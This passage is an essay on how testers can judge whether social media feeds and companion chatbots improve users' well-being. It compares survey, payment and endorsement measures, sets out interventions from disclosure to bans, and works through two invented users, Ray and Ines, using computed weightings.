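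If the aim is to respect users, life satisfaction is a better measure than mood. But the product may have influenced the standard by which users judge their lives. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises this problem for public institutions, which can shape people's aspirations as well as their circumstances. A flattering chatbot could do the same, and the tester would then defer to an opinion that the chatbot helped form.

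The legal scholar Matthew Adler questions whether survey answers express people's preferences about their lives. His *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (2013) considers two defences of using surveys in policy, that they are evidence of how far people have what they prefer and that they are evidence of how good people's experiences are. The first defence faces several obstacles, each of which could apply to Marta. She may use the scale differently after a month offline, or want different things from life than the people she is compared with. She may also misjudge how well her life meets her own standards, or think the question is about her week rather than her life.

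If those obstacles are serious, only the second defence of the surveys remains, and the charge of paternalism returns. A tester who reads Marta's 7 as a measure of how she feels, rather than as her own considered judgement, cannot claim to defer to her and has to explain why feelings should decide the matter.

Some philosophers propose that policy should promote whatever the people it affects see as good for them, such as pleasure for those who value pleasure and excellence for those who value excellence. The tester would then no longer choose the measure. The proposal counts a person's values about her own life but not her passing preferences, so Marta's wish to read one more post wouldn't count. Critics object that a policymaker can't treat people's values as evidence of their well-being without some theory of what well-being is. That is a fair philosophical objection, but a tester can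 still ask people what they value and report the results separately for each group.

### From judging to intervening

Even if everyone agreed that the average user would feel slightly better without a feed, that judgement wouldn't settle what anybody may do about the feed. The possible measures differ greatly in how far they override people's choices.

| Measure | What Marta can still do | What the evidence should show |
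|---|---|---|
| Publish the result | Everything she could do before | The effect is real, and the notice describes it fairly |
| Offer a break, with reminders or a payment | Refuse, or return early | A reasonable number of people benefit, and they can end the break easily |
| Switch off the ranking by default | Turn it back on | Most users would keep it off if they understood the effect |
| Ban the product | Nothing, unless she finds a way round the ban | The harm is large and widely shared, or users themselves want everyone to stop |

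Loewenstein and Ubel favour measures near the top of this table. They recommend telling people, thoroughly and convincingly, how an outcome would affect their moods, and then letting them decide on whatever grounds they like. Marta would learn that people felt slightly better after four weeks away, and could decide that she cared more about her class.

Informing people well is difficult. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a choice between two operations for colon cancer, each of which cures 80 per cent of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20 per cent die. With the second, 16 per cent die and 4 per cent survive with a complication, such as chronic diarrhoea. More than nine in ten people said they would prefer any of the complications to death, so the second operation was better for them, but most people chose the first. Attempts to correct the mistake had little success.

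The order of the facts can also influence people. Patients who read about a treatment's risks before its benefits make different choices from those who read about the benefits first. A notice about Facebook could begin with the gain in well-being from leaving or with the $100 that the median user wanted for doing so. The tester should randomise the order and check whether it changes people's decisions. She should also check how people feel afterwards, because a warning can reduce the pleasure of those who ignore it, as a calorie label might for someone who eats the cake anyway.

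Defaults limit choice more than they appear to, because many people never change them, whether they concern a pension or a privacy setting. A company that switches off its ranking by default therefore decides what most users will see. Supporters of "libertarian paternalism", a term popularised by Thaler and Sunstein, accept this because some default is unavoidable and people can still opt out. That argument is particularly strong for feeds, because the company has already chosen a default, usually to increase use.

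Offering a break can achieve much of what a ban would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 users would gain 0.4 points of life satisfaction from leaving an app and 30 would lose 0.2. A ban would produce a total gain of 70 × 0.4 − 30 × 0.2 = 22 points. If the company offered a break instead, and 50 of the 70 took it along with five of the 30, the gain would be 50 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.2 = 19 points. The offer would produce 86 per cent of the ban's benefit without overriding anyone's choice. But if only 20 of the 70 accepted, along with the same five, the gain would fall to 7 points, and the case for a stronger measure would improve.

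A ban can even be based on users' choices. In the study by Bursztyn and his colleagues, 60 per cent of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave. Collective deactivation would have given them a result they wanted but couldn't bring about alone, though it would have overridden the choices of the other 40 per cent.

Since no user can decide such questions alone, Loewenstein and Ubel suggest putting them to a deliberative panel. A random sample of the population would hear from experts about what people actually experience, take their time discussing it, and propose a policy. The panel could weigh the calmer month against the missed news without treating either as all that matters to anyone. Its members would still impose their decision on people who weren't on the panel, but as a majority of informed citizens rather than as experts on happiness.

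### Asking for the user's considered view

A tester can find a middle ground between the price users name in advance and their ratings during a break by asking for their judgement when they are better informed or calmer. The tester could ask whether they endorse the change afterwards, whether they would pay for a limit on their own use, or how much weight they give to different parts of their lives.

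**Endorsement afterwards** lets users correct their forecasts from experience, and about 80 per cent of those who took the 2018 Facebook break endorsed it. But people may endorse a change only because they have got used to it, and might equally have endorsed their old life if they had kept it. The tester should therefore also ask people who kept the product whether they are glad they did. It is also easier to say that a break was good than to take another, and the Facebook users still wanted to be paid for a second one.

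**Paying for a limit** on app use, as participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment did, is a choice that costs money, so it is less open to wishful answers. However, judging a product by such choices favors what people want when they plan their evening over what they want during it, and Bernheim and Rangel would want someone to justify that preference. It also misses people whose problem isn't self-control. Someone who uses an app only as long as she intends to, but wrongly believes that it cheers her up, would see no reason to buy a limit.

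**Weighing the parts of life** means asking the user to divide 100 points among things she might care about, such as calm, friendship and knowing the news. The tester measures how each one changes during a break from the product and combines the changes using her weights. This comes closest to the proposal that policy should follow people's values. But the tester writes the list, so a user can't give weight to something that isn't on it.

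Two invented users show how these standards can conflict. Ray uses Facebook for an hour a day, and his answers resemble the averages in the trials. He asks for $90 to leave for four weeks, and his life satisfaction rises by 0.2 points. Afterward he says the break did him good, and he wants $77 to repeat it. He would also pay $4 for a feature that limits his use.

Ray gives 50 points to calm, 20 to contact with friends and 30 to keeping up with the news. On scales from 0 to 10, his calm rises by 0.6 during the break, his contact with friends falls by 0.2, and his knowledge of the news falls by 0.5:

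0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.11

He is slightly better off without Facebook by his own weights. If he moved ten points of weight from calm to news, the difference would be zero.

Suppose Ines has moved to a new city and talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every evening, which is as long as she intends. She asks for $150 to give it up for a month and wouldn't pay for a limit on her use. During the month, her life satisfaction falls by 0.3 points because the evenings are hard. But she starts calling old friends, and at the end she says she is glad she stopped, although a month earlier she was glad to have the companion. These answers are invented, because no trial has yet taken a companion away from people who use it for company.

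She gives 30 points to calm, 30 to not feeling lonely and 40 to time with friends. Calm falls by 0.4, her score for not feeling lonely falls by 0.1, and time with friends rises by 0.5:

−0.3 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05

| Standard | Ray and Facebook | Ines and the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the break | Better off with it: wants $90 to leave | Better off with it: wants $150 to leave |
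| Life satisfaction | Better off without it: up 0.2 | Better off with it: down 0.3 without it |
| Endorsement afterwards | Better off without it, though he wants $77 to leave again | Better off without it, though she endorsed the companion before |
| Paying for a limit | Better off using it less | No sign that she uses it too much |
| Her or his own weights | Slightly better off without it | Very slightly better off without it |

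In Ray's case, life satisfaction conflicts with his price but agrees with his later view and his weights. A company could offer him the limit he is willing to pay for, which would give him some of the benefit without overriding his choices. Since he would want to be paid to leave again, neither the company nor a government has good grounds for closing his account, even though most of the measures in the table favour his leaving.

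For Ines, life satisfaction and the price both favour the companion, but her later opinion conflicts with them. A tester who treated well-being as the more protective standard would conclude that the companion was good for her, and would miss that she rang friends and was glad she did. But the evidence against the companion is fragile. Moving six of her 100 points from time with friends to calm would reverse the result of the weighing, and her view of the companion depends on when she is asked.

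The tester can collect all five answers from every participant and report how often the answers agree and how often each type of conflict occurs. If four in five users resembled Ray and would buy a limit, a company would have good reason to set one by default and let the others remove it. If most resembled Ines, the evidence would support only telling users what happened in the trial and making a break easy to take.
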